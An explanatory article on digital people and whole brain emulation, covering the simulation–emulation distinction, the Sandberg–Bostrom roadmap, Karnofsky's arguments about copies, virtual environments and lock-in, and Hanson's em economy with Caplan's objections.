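# Digital people and mind uploading as a transformative technology

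## What digital people, uploads and brain emulations are

A digital person would be a mind that runs as software and has the abilities of a human being, such as holding a conversation, learning a trade or changing its opinions. Nobody has built one. The best-studied route is whole brain emulation, which would mean scanning a human brain in fine detail and running a working model of it on a computer. If the model kept the memories and character of the person whose brain was scanned, it would be a mind upload.

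### Digital people

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in *Digital people would be an even bigger deal* (2021) that digital people could raise productivity to unprecedented levels. A companion piece on his blog Cold Takes, *Digital People FAQ*, explains the idea using a video game. In Madden NFL 98, a figure named after the American football player Jerry Rice runs, catches, drops passes and takes tackles roughly as the real Rice did, within the limits of 1997 technology. Later games did this better. Karnofsky asks readers to suppose that designers kept improving the figure until it gave interviews to virtual reporters, joked with its virtual children and filed its virtual taxes exactly as the real Rice would have. He holds that the figure would then have a mind that works just like Rice's, and would be a digital person.

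Karnofsky's argument about digital people covers anything that meets two conditions. It must have moral value and human rights, as other people do, and it must handle its surroundings with at least the skill and ingenuity of people today. He treats an upload as only the easiest example to imagine. Engineers who understood both conditions well enough might design such a mind from scratch, without scanning a brain. Karnofsky thinks it reasonably likely that digital people will be quite unlike present-day humans by the time they are possible, or soon after.

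The second condition alone would include any sufficiently capable AI system, so the first does much to narrow the definition. Karnofsky allows that a future might contain very capable AI systems with no moral value alongside conscious digital beings with few skills. He thinks most of his conclusions would still hold if one treated the two kinds as a team.

A digital person could also act outside its virtual world. It might use a virtual screen and keyboard to answer real emails and join video calls, or it might steer a robot, seeing and hearing through the robot's cameras and microphones.

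Game designers match behaviour, but Karnofsky's Jerry Rice story jumps from a figure that acts exactly like Rice to one whose mind works like his. Neuroscientists who model brains have separate terms for matching behaviour and matching how the mind works.

### Simulation and emulation

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, a survey of the field by Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, defines a simulation as a model that matches a system's outputs, given the same inputs and starting conditions, without necessarily reproducing its internal workings. An emulation matches the outputs by carrying out the same internal causal steps as the original, at a chosen level of biophysical detail.

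The distinction comes from *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), which borrowed it from computer science. A program that lets a modern machine run software for an old one emulates the old machine's memory and processor. It does not reproduce the electronics underneath, because only how the old machine handles stored information affects the result.

Sandberg and Bostrom also give a formal version. Suppose a system has a state $x(t)$ that changes by a rule $f$ as inputs $I$ arrive, so that $x(t+1) = f(I, x(t))$. Its outputs are $O(t) = g(x(t))$. A model has its own state $X$, rule $F$ and output function $G$. It simulates the system if the same inputs and nearly the same starting state lead to nearly the same outputs. It emulates the system if, in addition, $F$ is the same rule as $f$ except for a one-to-one relabelling of the states. This relabelling would let a computer stand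 in for tissue. For example, a number in memory can represent the voltage across a cell membrane, provided the number changes as the voltage would have.

No model of a brain could pass this test if it were applied strictly. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so a tiny error in the starting state grows until the model and the original diverge. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a weaker standard, which requires only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's random noise. An emulation that met this standard would say things the person might well have said, but it would not predict what the person will say on a given day.

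Whether a model counts as an emulation depends on the chosen level. A model could reproduce the electrical signalling between cells step by step while only approximating the chemistry inside each cell. It would then be an emulation at the level of signalling and a simulation at the level of chemistry.

Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a diary. Suppose engineers train a large language model, a program that learns to predict text, on everything one person has written in a diary. The model learns the statistical patterns of the writing and can imitate the diarist's style and opinions convincingly, as long as the questions stay close to what the diary covers. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the model will most likely invent a plausible answer, because it has no trace of the event. An emulation of the diarist's brain would contain whatever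 physical trace the event had left, and would either recall the event or report having no memory of it.

The trouble is a shortage of information, and a cleverer model would not cure it. A diary of a million words holds around 50 million bits. Sandberg and Bostrom put the number of connections in a human brain, each with its own strength, at $10^{14}$ or more, which is about two million connections for every bit in the diary. Vast numbers of different brains could have written the same pages. Better training would make the invented memory more convincing without making it true. (The contrast is a little too clean, since people misremember as well. A faithful emulation would sometimes invent a childhood scene, but it would go wrong where the author would have gone wrong.)

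People use these terms more loosely outside the report. Karnofsky's "detailed simulation" of a person is an emulation by the report's definition. Maximilian Schons, who led the report, calls language models successful "brain simulation models" in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*. But in his essay *Building Brains on a Computer*, he says they are not brain simulators, because their architecture is unlike a brain's.

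### What a brain contains

A neuron is a nerve cell that receives signals through branching fibres called dendrites and sends them out along another fibre, the axon. The signal is a spike, a brief electrical pulse also known as an action potential. Spikes reach other neurons through junctions called synapses, and a single neuron can have up to about 10,000 synapses, according to *Emerging memristive neurons for neuromorphic computing and sensing*. Some synapses excite the receiving neuron, making it more likely to fire, and others inhibit it.

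A connectome is a complete map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses between them. Synapses strengthen, weaken, appear and disappear with experience. Brains learn and remember through these changes, which are called plasticity. In neuromodulation, chemicals such as dopamine alter how whole groups of neurons respond, so the same circuit can behave differently in a drowsy animal and an alert one. The brain also has roughly as many non-neuronal cells as neurons. Most are glia, which support and nourish neurons, but how much they contribute to thought is uncertain.

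The usual figure for a human brain, 86 billion neurons, rests on thin evidence. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, traced it to a 2009 study of four male brains and calculated that those data support only an average somewhere between 73 and 99 billion. A later study of five elderly women's brains gave a range of 61 to 73 billion, and nobody has explained the gap. This uncertainty hardly matters for emulation, because the uncertainty about how much detail each neuron needs is larger by many powers of ten. For comparison, an adult fruit fly has about 140,000 neurons and a mouse about 70 million.

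### What an emulation would require

Zanichelli and colleagues divide brain emulation into three capabilities. The first is recording the activity of neurons in a living brain. The second is mapping the brain's structure, which currently means preserving the brain after death, slicing it and imaging the slices, a process that destroys it. The third is running a model built from both kinds of data and giving it a robotic or virtual body that supplies sensations and carries out movements.

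A map shows which neurons connect to which, but not how strongly or quickly each one responds. Recordings of neural activity help fill in those values. Modellers can also hold some recordings back and test whether the finished model predicts them.

How complete must a model be before it deserves the name? On the report's website, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the team set out what they call a minimal brain emulation. Such a model must:

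- include approximately all of the brain's neurons;
- follow an accurate connectome, down to individual synapses;
- represent the diversity of cell types;
- treat each neuron as at least a "point neuron", a unit that sums its inputs and fires past a threshold but has no internal shape;
- run at the timescale of spikes, which is a matter of milliseconds.

The report defines "whole" as at least 90 percent of the brain's neurons, while the website defines it as at least 95 percent of the neurons across 95 percent of the brain's volume.

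A model that meets these conditions is a candidate, but it may still be inaccurate. The conditions also leave out plasticity, neuromodulation and the body, so a model could qualify without being able to learn. That may be acceptable in a study of how flies groom themselves, but not in a digital person, who has to form new memories. Schons's own working definition in his guide is much stricter, adding the growth and pruning of connections, neurons with several internal compartments, non-neuronal cells, interacting neuromodulators and a virtual body.

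### From early proposals to the 2008 roadmap

Sandberg and Bostrom trace the idea to J. D. Bernal's *The World, the Flesh and the Devil* (1929), which imagined people gradually replacing their brain cells with synthetic ones, with no break in consciousness. In Arthur C. Clarke's novel *The City and the Stars* (1956), a central computer stores the citizens' minds and repeatedly returns them to new bodies. Giulio Prisco, in *First mind uploading proposal, 1971* (2010), credits the first scientific proposal to George M. Martin, a researcher on ageing. Martin suggested preserving brains at low temperatures until later generations could read their contents into powerful computers.

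The best-known early version is by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who described it in his book *Mind Children* and in an article adapted from it, *After Life* (1989). A robot surgeon rests a hand full of instruments on the brain of a conscious patient. The surgeon measures the top layer of tissue, writes a program that models it, and adjusts the program until its signals match the real ones. The patient can press a button to switch from the tissue to the model, and should notice no difference. Once the patient is satisfied, the surgeon makes the switch permanent, removes the tissue and repeats the process on the next layer down. At the end the skull is empty and the mind is running on the computer beside the bed. Moravec also noted that the owner of such a mind could speed it up a thousandfold or make several copies.

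His surgeon still often appears in arguments about consciousness and identity. Sandberg and Bostrom thought the method was unlikely to be the first route to uploading, because the machinery would have to scan and replace living tissue at the same time. More practical work began with a 1989 technical report by the computer scientist Ralph Merkle, who examined the electron microscopy and image analysis needed to map a whole human brain and judged that such a map was a few decades away. In 1994 the economist Robin Hanson published the first study of how copyable minds would affect an economy.

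Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap grew out of a workshop at Oxford in May 2007. It turned the scenario of brain emulation into a set of assumptions that experiments could test. One is that a brain can be emulated without anyone understanding how it produces thought. A sufficiently detailed inventory of its parts, and of the local rules by which each part affects its neighbours, should be enough to reproduce the behaviour of the whole.

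A second, more important assumption is what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, which means that there is some level of detail below which the particulars stop mattering. Physicists can predict the output of a laser without following each atom, but they can't do this for a turbulent fluid, because small eddies keep disturbing large ones. Sandberg and Bostrom concede that whole brain emulation would be infeasible if brains were like turbulence at every scale.

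They adapted a list of eleven levels from the neuroscientist John Fiala to show where the cut-off might lie. From level 4 onwards, each level includes everything in the one before it.

| Level | What the model represents |
|---|---|
| 1. Computational module | Information processing in the abstract, as in classic AI |
| 2. Brain region connectivity | Brain areas as functional units, wired in the pattern typical of the species |
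| 3. Analog network population | Average activity of neurons or groups of neurons |
| 4. Spiking neural network | Individual spikes and the changing state of synapses |
| 5. Electrophysiology | Ion channels, currents, voltages and modulation |
| 6. Metabolome | Concentrations of neurotransmitters and other small molecules |
| 7. Proteome | Protein concentrations and gene activity |
| 8. Protein complexes | How proteins are joined together |
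| 9. Distribution of complexes | Where those assemblies sit inside the cell |
| 10. Single molecules | The random behaviour of individual molecules |
| 11. Quantum | Quantum interactions in and between molecules |

Computing demands rise steeply at finer levels of detail, while coarser models require more theory, because a modeller who leaves out the neurons has to know what they were computing. In an informal poll, most of the workshop's participants thought emulation would require the detail of levels 4 to 6. Two were more optimistic about coarser models, and two thought that early emulations might have to go as deep as level 8 or 9.

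That was the opinion of one small and sympathetic group, and no experiment has since replaced it. Zanichelli and colleagues still describe which biological details are necessary as a central, unresolved question. Their minimal brain emulation uses spiking point neurons, which puts it at about level 4, the least detailed end of the range the workshop favoured. They estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide were working directly on brain emulation in 2025, and probably no more than 5,000 including neighbouring fields.

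### The questions at issue

The roadmap's criteria for success rise from a parts list, through a model that behaves like one individual brain, to three further achievements: filling a human social role, having conscious experience, and being a continuation of the original person. Sandberg and Bostrom set those last three aside as too poorly understood. Most of the controversy lies there, and a view on one point commits nobody to a view on the next. Karnofsky, for instance, sees no sign that neuroscientists are close to uploading anyone. He thinks digital people could arrive within decades all the same, because advanced AI might speed up the science, and he expects them to transform the economy even if they turn out to feel nothing. The disputes divide into five:

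- Could anyone build a working emulation of a human brain?
- Would it be cheap enough to run that it could compete with human workers and with AI?
- Would it come before artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do?
- Would it be conscious?
- Would it be the same person as the one whose brain was scanned, or somebody new who remembers that person's life?

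## The case that digital people would transform the world

These disputes matter because of what digital people might do if anyone could make them. Karnofsky pictures a world in which humans as we know them are no longer the main force. His case rests on two properties: software can duplicate a mind, and whoever runs the software can fully control the mind's surroundings. He thinks any technology with both properties would have similar consequences, and uses digital people as his example because they make the consequences easy to imagine.

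Fiction about uploading tends to focus on escaping death, which Karnofsky considers minor compared with the other changes digital people could bring. He took much of his picture from *The Age of Em*, Hanson's book forecasting a world of brain emulations, though he doubts that a real world of digital people would look much like it. Karnofsky thinks workers who can be copied might bring unprecedented economic growth, and some of his other predictions are just as radical.

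### Copies as experimental controls

Karnofsky suspects that social science lags behind physics and chemistry because clean comparisons between people are hard to make. Suppose a woman wants to know whether meditation would help her. Researchers can compare people who meditate with people who don't, but the two groups differ in many other ways. They can also run a randomised trial, in which chance decides who meditates, but such trials are expensive, need many participants and often give ambiguous results. Even a clear result shows only the average effect across participants, which may differ from the effect on her.

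A digital person could make a copy of herself and have the copy meditate for several years, perhaps sped up so that the original waited only days. If she liked the result, she could take up meditation herself and make all her later copies from a version of her that had benefited from it.

A rough calculation shows how much this might help. Suppose the true benefit is a fifth of the standard deviation between people. An ordinary trial needs about 400 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it, mostly because it has to average out the differences between participants. If identical copies of one person differed only 30 percent as much as strangers do, about 35 pairs of copies would be enough, provided the benefit is similar for everyone. The 30 percent is invented, since nobody knows how quickly copies would drift apart. A single pair would prove little, because the two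 would differ by chance alone. But the woman could run a hundred copies and learn what years of meditation do to her in particular, which nobody can learn from a trial today.

In Karnofsky's more drastic example of an experiment, researchers could pay New Yorkers to make copies of themselves who move to Chicago. Any copy who regretted the move could replace itself with a new copy of the person who stayed. Digital people could also test themselves for prejudice by having several copies hear the same argument from speakers of different apparent race or gender, then comparing the copies' conclusions.

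Some familiar problems would remain. A copy knows whether it is meditating, and may feel better because it expects to. Moving one copy to Chicago also reveals little about what would happen if a million people moved. Tristan Williams, commenting on the Effective Altruism Forum, wondered whether a virtual world could ever be chaotic enough for its results to apply to the real one. This is a serious problem for applying the findings to biological people, but it matters less to digital people, who would live in virtual worlds anyway.

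### Temporary copies

A copy might spend years meditating for the original's benefit because it shares her curiosity, expects payment, or thinks of the original as itself. The original could predict whether the copy would cooperate by asking herself what she would do, since the copy would start out in the same state of mind.

Karnofsky, in *Imagining yourself as a digital person (two sketches)*, works through a case in which the copy has second thoughts. A digital person with a deadline pays a company to make a copy that will write half of a report. The copy wakes in a hotel room, joins a video call with the original and learns, with some alarm, that it is the temporary one. It has three options:

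- It can do the work, have dinner with its favourite people and go to sleep for good. The original tells it that this is much like any other night, because someone with the same memories, minus one day, will wake up tomorrow.
- It can do the work and then retire to a community of other former temporary copies, which runs very slowly and so costs little.
- It can stay at full speed as, in effect, the original's identical twin. Neither of them may then make a temporary copy again.

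Running a retired digital person slowly reduces the cost per calendar year but not the total. If cost is proportional to speed, a retiree who runs at a thousandth of normal speed costs a thousandth as much per year but takes 40,000 years to experience 40 years of life, so the total computation is the same. Whoever pays still gains, because most of the bill falls far in the future, when computing may be cheaper, but the retiree has to trust somebody to honour the arrangement for 40,000 years.

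Temporary copies would be most useful for trying many things at once. Karnofsky imagines a person making hundreds of copies, each trying a different way of solving a problem or learning a skill. The person would then duplicate the most successful copy many times, and the others would retire.

### Control of the surroundings

Programmers would create a virtual environment by generating signals for the light, sound and touch that a digital person would receive in a real place. They could leave out hunger, disease and disabling pain. They could also prevent people from punching each other by giving the software no way to transmit a punch. Digital people would still need computers to run on, but Karnofsky thinks they could be free from every other material need.

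A hostile server owner would have almost unlimited power over the digital people running on it. If the law let owners run whatever they liked, they could force copies to work, experiment on them, or publish them for strangers to abuse. A reader posting as e102 described a subtler method, in which the owner repeatedly restores a person from a backup and tries a different argument each time until one makes the person comply. The victim would remember only the last attempt, and so couldn't learn from earlier ones as a prisoner can from earlier interrogations.

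Controlling someone's surroundings does not give the same control over their character. As Karnofsky points out, engineers might run a model of a brain without knowing how to make its owner more charming. Alex Lintz worried on the forum that digital people would remove the brain's limits on pleasure and lose interest in everything else. Lintz assumed that engineers would by then understand the mind thoroughly, whereas the goal of Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap is to copy a brain without understanding it. Still, engineers might find a way to remove those limits by trial and error on copies. Another commenter, Daniel Kokotajlo, replied that blissful digital people would lose power and wealth to those who kept competing, unless a central authority or strictly enforced rules prevented it.

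### Space settlement and lock-in

Fast economic growth would probably bring fast population growth. Digital people might eventually leave the solar system to find energy and metal for more computers. They could live wherever computers run and would not need breathable air, food or gravity. Robots could do the mining and build the solar panels and factories. Karnofsky concludes that settling the galaxy would be much easier for digital people than for biological humans, and that their numbers could become staggering.

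Distance also plays a part in lock-in, the prediction he finds most disturbing. In a locked-in society, basic features such as who rules or which ideology dominates stay fixed indefinitely, perhaps for billions of years. In his example, a community of digital people forms its own government, which turns authoritarian and repeals their rights. The leader then has the virtual environment reprogrammed so that if anyone is about to take the leader's place, the software blocks the action or resets the whole community, people included, to an earlier state. An outsider could still hack or destroy the server, but by then it might be light years from anyone who wanted to. The same method could also be used for good, such as preventing any dictator from ever taking power.

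A few months later, in *Weak point in "most important century"* (2021), Karnofsky called this part of his argument "pretty hand-wavy" and tried to strengthen it. He listed what has brought down past rulers: their own deaths, the turnover of generations, their inability to watch everyone, natural disasters, and many governments' desire to keep improving things. Digital people need not die, and a community that had filled its servers might have no new generations. A ruler who controlled the server could monitor everyone in it, using copies of himself as police.

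### Whether a locked-in society would last

Random hardware faults are probably the easiest threat to deal with. Karnofsky, citing informal notes by the physicist Jess Riedel, relies on digital error correction, which means keeping several copies of every important record and using them to reverse any change. Suppose there are five copies, and each has a one in a thousand chance of corruption between checks. A majority vote fails only if at least three go wrong together, which has a probability of about

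$$\binom{5}{3}(10^{-3})^3 = 10^{-8}.$$

With eleven copies, the chance is below one in a thousand trillion. But that figure holds only if faults are independent, and a design flaw or a saboteur could corrupt every copy at once. The machines also wear out, so somebody has to keep making parts. Exempting the repairers from the resets means their loyalties can change, while resetting them erases what they have learned about the failing machines.

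The reset has problems of its own. Software can easily check who is president, but would find it much harder to check whether the president still has any power, or whether a religion that has kept its name still teaches the same things. A reset also restores the conditions that led to the trouble, so a community on the verge of revolt would tend to reach that point again, and might spend a billion years repeating the same few decades.

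Hanson doubts that immortal minds would have stable values. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), a response to the philosopher William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, he points out that cities and nations outlive their members but still change greatly. He adds that people's values shift within a lifetime, and that software can last forever but in practice "consistently rots". The software example is the weakest. Programs rot mostly because the systems around them change, and a sealed environment might prevent that, though a sealed society would be slow to adapt to its rivals.

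Karnofsky thinks rivalry is the threat that technology is least likely to remove, because governments of digital people could still attack one another. He offers three ways it might end. The first group to build AI that automates research could gain the equivalent of several centuries' lead within months and take over. The major powers could agree to divide the galaxy between them. Or space settlements might be easier to defend than to attack.

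In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi fears the opposite problem, an "evolutionary future" in which competition pushes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen, as he thinks it did when farming arose. He identifies three conditions that could prevent this: a world government, strong coordination between many powers, or a strong advantage for defenders. Much the same conditions would let a regime lock itself in.

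Karnofsky also argues that societies should eventually end up locked in, because an open society keeps getting new chances to become locked in, whereas a locked-in one may never reopen. This works only if locked-in societies almost never fail. Suppose a fraction $a$ of open societies lock in each century and a fraction $b$ of locked-in ones break down. The locked-in share then settles at $a/(a+b)$, which is all societies if $b$ is zero but only half of them if $b$ equals $a$. Nobody has a good estimate of either number, but Hanson's examples are reasons to think $b$ is well above zero. He adds that any power that dominated Earth would have to compete with alien civilisations in roughly a billion years.

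Lock-in therefore looks possible for a society without serious rivals but doubtful otherwise. Karnofsky says he is far from confident about it. He thinks that if competition continued, the long-run result might still be predictable, with the hardest-working and most aggressive minds filling the galaxy. Even if nothing were ever locked in, this century might be the last chance to shape the change from a world run by humans to one run by something very different.

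### Which effects need digital people

Many of these effects would follow from any sufficiently capable software, whether or not it was copied from a human brain. Others depend on digital people being able to benefit or suffer.

| Effect | Could capable software with no human original produce it? | Would it remain if digital people felt nothing? |
|---|---|---|
| Higher productivity | Yes | Yes |
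| Experiments on how to live | No, they need faithful copies of particular people | Mostly |
| Freedom from disease and violence | Only if the software had experiences | No |
| Abuse by whoever owns the server | Only if the software had experiences | No |
| Space settlement | Yes | Yes, with less at stake |
| Lock-in | Partly: software could police a society, but a reset needs digital inhabitants | Yes, with less at stake |

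Copying may be the wrong strategy for software that is unlike a brain. Lintz suggested that a company or government would do better to give one trusted mind far more computing power than to make many copies of it. Karnofsky replied that a mind closely based on a human brain might gain little from the extra power, so copying it could work better. He thought it was hard to say which approach would be better for other designs.

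Karnofsky argues in his Cold Takes FAQ that the conclusions about productivity and social science would barely change if digital people were not conscious. A copy that felt nothing would still describe its mood as the conscious original would, so its reports would still be evidence of how meditation, for example, affects the original. Digital people would also still believe they were conscious, and could still expand through space and try to lock in their values. Biological humans would have a great deal at stake, because the digital majority would decide how they lived.

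If digital people felt nothing, the moral conclusions would not hold, because a virtual world could neither benefit its inhabitants by eliminating disease nor harm them through cruelty. A reader posting as jlanef pointed out that if scanning also destroys the brain, people who uploaded themselves in the hope of living forever would have killed themselves by mistake.

### Where the outcome turns good or bad

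Karnofsky thinks a world of digital people could be very good or very bad, and that its early years might permanently determine which. He stresses the dangers of locking things in too hastily and spreading through the galaxy too quickly, either of which could make a badly run society enormous and permanent. A good outcome requires, at a minimum, basic rights for digital people from the start and a long, patient period in which people become wiser, perhaps with the help of better social science.

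The commenter Frank_R thought the bad outcomes more likely. He argued that only a world government that monitored every computer able to run digital people could prevent those outcomes, and that a benevolent world government is centuries away, while uploading might arrive by 2100. Karnofsky answered that large numbers of digital people committed to human rights would have a good chance of broadly succeeding, even if they failed to stop every case of abuse. He added that greater wealth and better social science might help people coordinate. A single undetected case could involve millions of copies on one server, which weakens his first answer.

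Rights that protect digital people have to last, but Karnofsky warns against fixing the rules too early. MacAskill describes a similar problem, which he calls the lock-in paradox, where people may need to lock in some institutions to prevent a worse lock-in later. Hanson objects that any authority strong enough to do this could freeze the world's values, and that MacAskill underrates the risk. Forethought's *Better Futures*, a series of essays on the long-term future, proposes explicitly temporary commitments, which could be a compromise.

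## The economics of workers who can be copied

Karnofsky expects digital people to bring unprecedented growth mainly because employers could copy them. Today a company can order new machines and have them running within months, but the people who operate them take about twenty years to raise and train. If a company could copy its best operator as easily as it installs a program, the supply of workers could grow as fast as the supply of machines.

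### How copying could speed up growth

In *The Duplicator*, Karnofsky studies this effect without computers. He borrows a machine from the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* that turns one person into two identical people. In his version, anyone can make any number of copies, each with the original's memories and skills, though every copy costs something to make. Copying people whose time is scarce would make a difference first. Jennifer Doudna, who won a Nobel Prize for co-inventing the gene-editing tool CRISPR, could have copies of herself run the experiments she has no time for, while other copies became physicists or chemists.

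Economists usually treat an economy's output as depending on its labour, its capital (machines, energy sources and nearly everything else besides labour) and its productivity, meaning how much it makes from a given amount of labour and capital. Extra people add labour, and they also have ideas that raise productivity. For most of history, higher output also let families raise more children, who grew up to have ideas that raised output further. In growth models that include this feedback loop, growth keeps accelerating under plausible assumptions.

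The loop broke during the past few centuries, when families began having fewer children as they grew richer, a change known as the demographic transition. Extra output now mostly makes people richer, and growth has been roughly steady. Karnofsky argues that the duplicator would restore the loop, because extra output could again be used to create more people, who would start as trained adults.

He illustrates this with an economy of 100 people who each make one unit of goods a year. They can copy one person for every ten units of output, and 100 people have enough ideas in a year to raise productivity by 5 percent. In the second year there are 110 people making 1.05 units each, so output is 115.5. If ideas keep rising in proportion to the population, output grows by about 16 percent in the first year, 38 percent in the tenth and 97 percent in the fourteenth. Without copying, output would grow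 by a steady 5 percent a year.

The example leaves out two obstacles. Good ideas may get harder to find, and copies need land, energy and metal, which are limited. A slightly fuller model shows how much these matter. Let $L$ be the number of workers, each with a fixed set of machines, and let output be $Y = A L^{1-\gamma}$, where $A$ is productivity and $\gamma$ is the importance of resources in fixed supply. Suppose people spend a constant share of output on new workers, and productivity grows at a rate proportional to $L/A^{\beta}$, where a larger $\beta$ means that ideas get harder to find more quickly. Growth then keeps accelerating if

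$$\beta\gamma < 1.$$

If $\beta$ is 3, for example, a society that doubles its productivity needs eight times as many people to keep productivity growing at the same rate. Growth would still accelerate as long as $\gamma$ was below one third. So the difficulty of finding ideas would not by itself prevent explosive growth, but a shortage of resources might, and resources would matter more as copies filled the planet.

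Economists disagree about how well the loop fits the historical record. Karnofsky notes that projecting the old pattern of acceleration forward would loosely imply an infinitely large economy sometime in the next century. That can't happen, but he thinks the economy could double every year or even every month before it reached physical limits.

Hanson's route to fast growth depends much less on new ideas. Hanson (2012), in the conference talk *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, pointed out that a worker with 1,000 machines is not much more productive than a worker with 500. In a textbook formula that gives capital a weight of one third in production, doubling the machines raises output by only 26 percent ($2^{1/3} \approx 1.26$), while doubling both machines and workers doubles output. Factories that made both could keep the economy growing at a fast, steady rate even if nobody invented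 anything, until raw materials ran short.

### Hanson's em economy

Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, imagines an uploaded contract lawyer. Somebody offers to pay for a copy of her. The copy would start without her spouse, possessions or job, but it could earn a living as a contract lawyer. If wages are well above what she needs to live on, she might agree even if the copy had to borrow the money for its own computer and pay it back. She has reason to keep agreeing until wages fall to the lowest income she would accept.

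Most uploads might refuse such offers, but a few willing ones would be enough to lower wages, if nobody stopped them and they didn't conspire to keep their pay high. Lawyers who demanded more would lose their work, and copies of one person might do much of the world's contract law. Hanson expected the same process to change what uploads value. Lenders would look for capable people who found life worth living even when it was hard, because they would be most likely to repay, and copies of those people would soon outnumber everyone else. People who copied themselves just because they liked having copies would multiply for a while but lose out in the long run.

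Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, develops this into a detailed forecast. An "em" is his short name for a brain emulation. He assumes competitive markets with little regulation, and ems that people can copy and speed up but not usefully redesign. He also assumes that other kinds of AI will be less than halfway to human abilities when ems arrive, which keeps ems in demand. By the time developers have scanned about 1,000 people and found as many useful adjustments to their minds, he expects almost all wages to be within a factor of four of what it costs to rent an em's hardware and supporting utilities. Economists call a wage that only just covers a worker's upkeep a subsistence wage. Biological workers would have to accept similar pay for the same work, and if running an em cost less than food and shelter, they couldn't live on it. (Nobody knows what running an em would cost, because nobody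 knows how much computation a brain requires.)

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) presents a formal model of AGI and reaches a similar conclusion about wages. In the model, as computing power expands, wages converge to the value of the computing resources needed to reproduce human work, and labour's share of national income falls towards zero. Hanson predicts that wages will make up a larger share of income, but he counts ems' earnings as wages, whereas Restrepo's labour is human. In both accounts, biological people's earnings from work become a tiny part of the economy. Restrepo still thinks people might keep many of their jobs. According to Fortune (2026), his reason is that much of today's work may not be important enough to spend computing power on.

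If a copy of the best worker costs no more than a copy of anyone else, employers have little reason to hire the second best. Hanson therefore expects most ems to be copies of very few people. In his 2012 talk he imagined trillions of copies of a few hundred people. In the book, most wages go to the 1,000 most productive "clans", each consisting of all the copies of one person. Their members would be about as exceptional as today's Olympic champions and heads of state, and might work 12 of every 24 hours they experienced.

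Ems would also run at different speeds. Hanson expects the cost of an em to be roughly proportional to its speed over a very wide range, and he takes 1,000 times human speed as typical. Managers would gain most from running fast. He describes a firm of 341 people in which each boss supervises four others. The top three levels contain 21 managers, who spend most of their time in meetings. One em running 21 times as fast could do all 21 jobs for about the same cost, with no need for meetings among them. Fast ems would need to live close together, because they would notice delays even in signals travelling at the speed of light. At 1,000 times human speed, two ems could chat naturally only within about 15 kilometres of each other, and Hanson expects most ems to live in a few dense cities.

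Humans would own the em economy, at least at first. They could no longer earn a living by working, but anyone with shares or land would get richer as the economy grew. People who owned nothing would gain nothing from this growth unless they were compensated. In 1994 Hanson advised readers to prepare by diversifying, for example by buying mutual funds or selling a fraction of their future wages. He thought governments should tax uploads and compensate those who lost out instead of banning uploading, though he conceded that political systems often fail to identify them.

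### How soon a copy would pay for itself

Suppose an em's hardware costs \$100,000 and the em earns \$200,000 a year above its running costs. It can pay for a copy in six months. If every em spends its whole surplus on copies, the number of ems doubles every six months, so 1,000 ems become about a million in five years.

That pace would not last if copies drove down each other's wages:

| Yearly surplus above running costs | Time to pay for a \$100,000 copy |
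|---|---|
| \$200,000 | 6 months |
| \$100,000 | 1 year |
| \$50,000 | 2 years |
| \$20,000 | 5 years |

If the hardware wears out after five years, an em with a surplus of \$20,000 can only replace its own computer, so the em population stops growing at that wage.

Cheaper hardware would speed up growth again. If ems designed and built computers that cost \$10,000, even a surplus of \$20,000 a year would pay for a copy in six months. Wages would also fall more slowly if employers bought enough machines and buildings for each new em. An economy could combine subsistence wages with fast growth, because the rent on an em's hardware would include a profit that the owner could spend on more hardware. But to double every month, the economy would need investments that paid for themselves in about a month. With a surplus of \$200,000 a year, the computer would have to cost less than \$17,000.

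### The case for a doubling time of one month

The world economy now doubles about every 15 years. Hanson uses a doubling time of one month for the em economy. Neither of his two arguments for this figure requires knowing the price of a computer.

Hanson argues that today's manufacturing could duplicate itself in a few weeks to a few months. He points to 3D printers that can print about half of their own parts in three days. If another machine could make the remaining parts as quickly, a printer could be reproduced in about a week. If those parts took ten times as long, it would take about five weeks. The printer may be a misleading example, because the parts it can't print include motors and electronics. Ems would probably need advanced chips, and a chip factory takes years to build. A design team running at 1,000 times human speed could do decades of planning in a couple of weeks, but it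 couldn't speed up physical steps such as waiting for concrete to set.

Hanson's other argument extrapolates from history. The world economy doubled roughly every 250,000 years when people were foragers and every 1,000 years when most were farmers. It now doubles every 15 years, so growth became about 250 times faster at the first transition and 67 times faster at the second. A similar jump from today's rate would give a doubling time of three weeks to three months. Hanson's book gives one week to one month, which shows how much the answer depends on rough estimates of ancient growth. He admits this is only a weak clue. Two jumps are very few to extrapolate from, and they give no reason to think brain emulation, rather than something else, would cause a third.

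If the economy doubled every month, it would grow $2^{12} = 4{,}096$-fold in a year, and \$1,000 invested at the same growth rate would become about \$4 million. For a typical em, running at 1,000 times human speed, a calendar month would last 83 subjective years, so the economy would seem to grow more slowly than ours does. Hanson expects the em era to last only a calendar year or two, and says little about what would follow it. He has continued to present the scenario publicly, including in *The Age of EM* (Hanson, 2026), a talk named after his book, at a Foresight Institute event in Puerto Rico.

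### Whether bottlenecks would hold growth back

Bryan Caplan, a fellow economist at George Mason University, reviewed *The Age of Em* for Econlib and called the monthly doubling its "single craziest claim". He thought hundreds of bottlenecks would prevent it, including regulators and shortages of natural resources and good locations. Zoning rules alone might be enough. If ems were bad at any crucial task, humans would have to do it at human speed. Caplan said he would be amazed if ems even doubled the world's growth rate.

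In *Caplan on Age of Em*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson answered that a sceptic could have used the same reasoning to rule out the jumps from foraging to farming and from farming to industry. Obstacles probably delayed those changes, but people eventually overcame them. He added that a city or nation that cleared the way for ems might quickly dominate the world, which would be a strong incentive to do it. Caplan replied on Econlib (2016) that monthly doubling would mean overcoming "an accelerating series of bottlenecks". He put the chance of it at one in a million or less, even if somebody did build ems.

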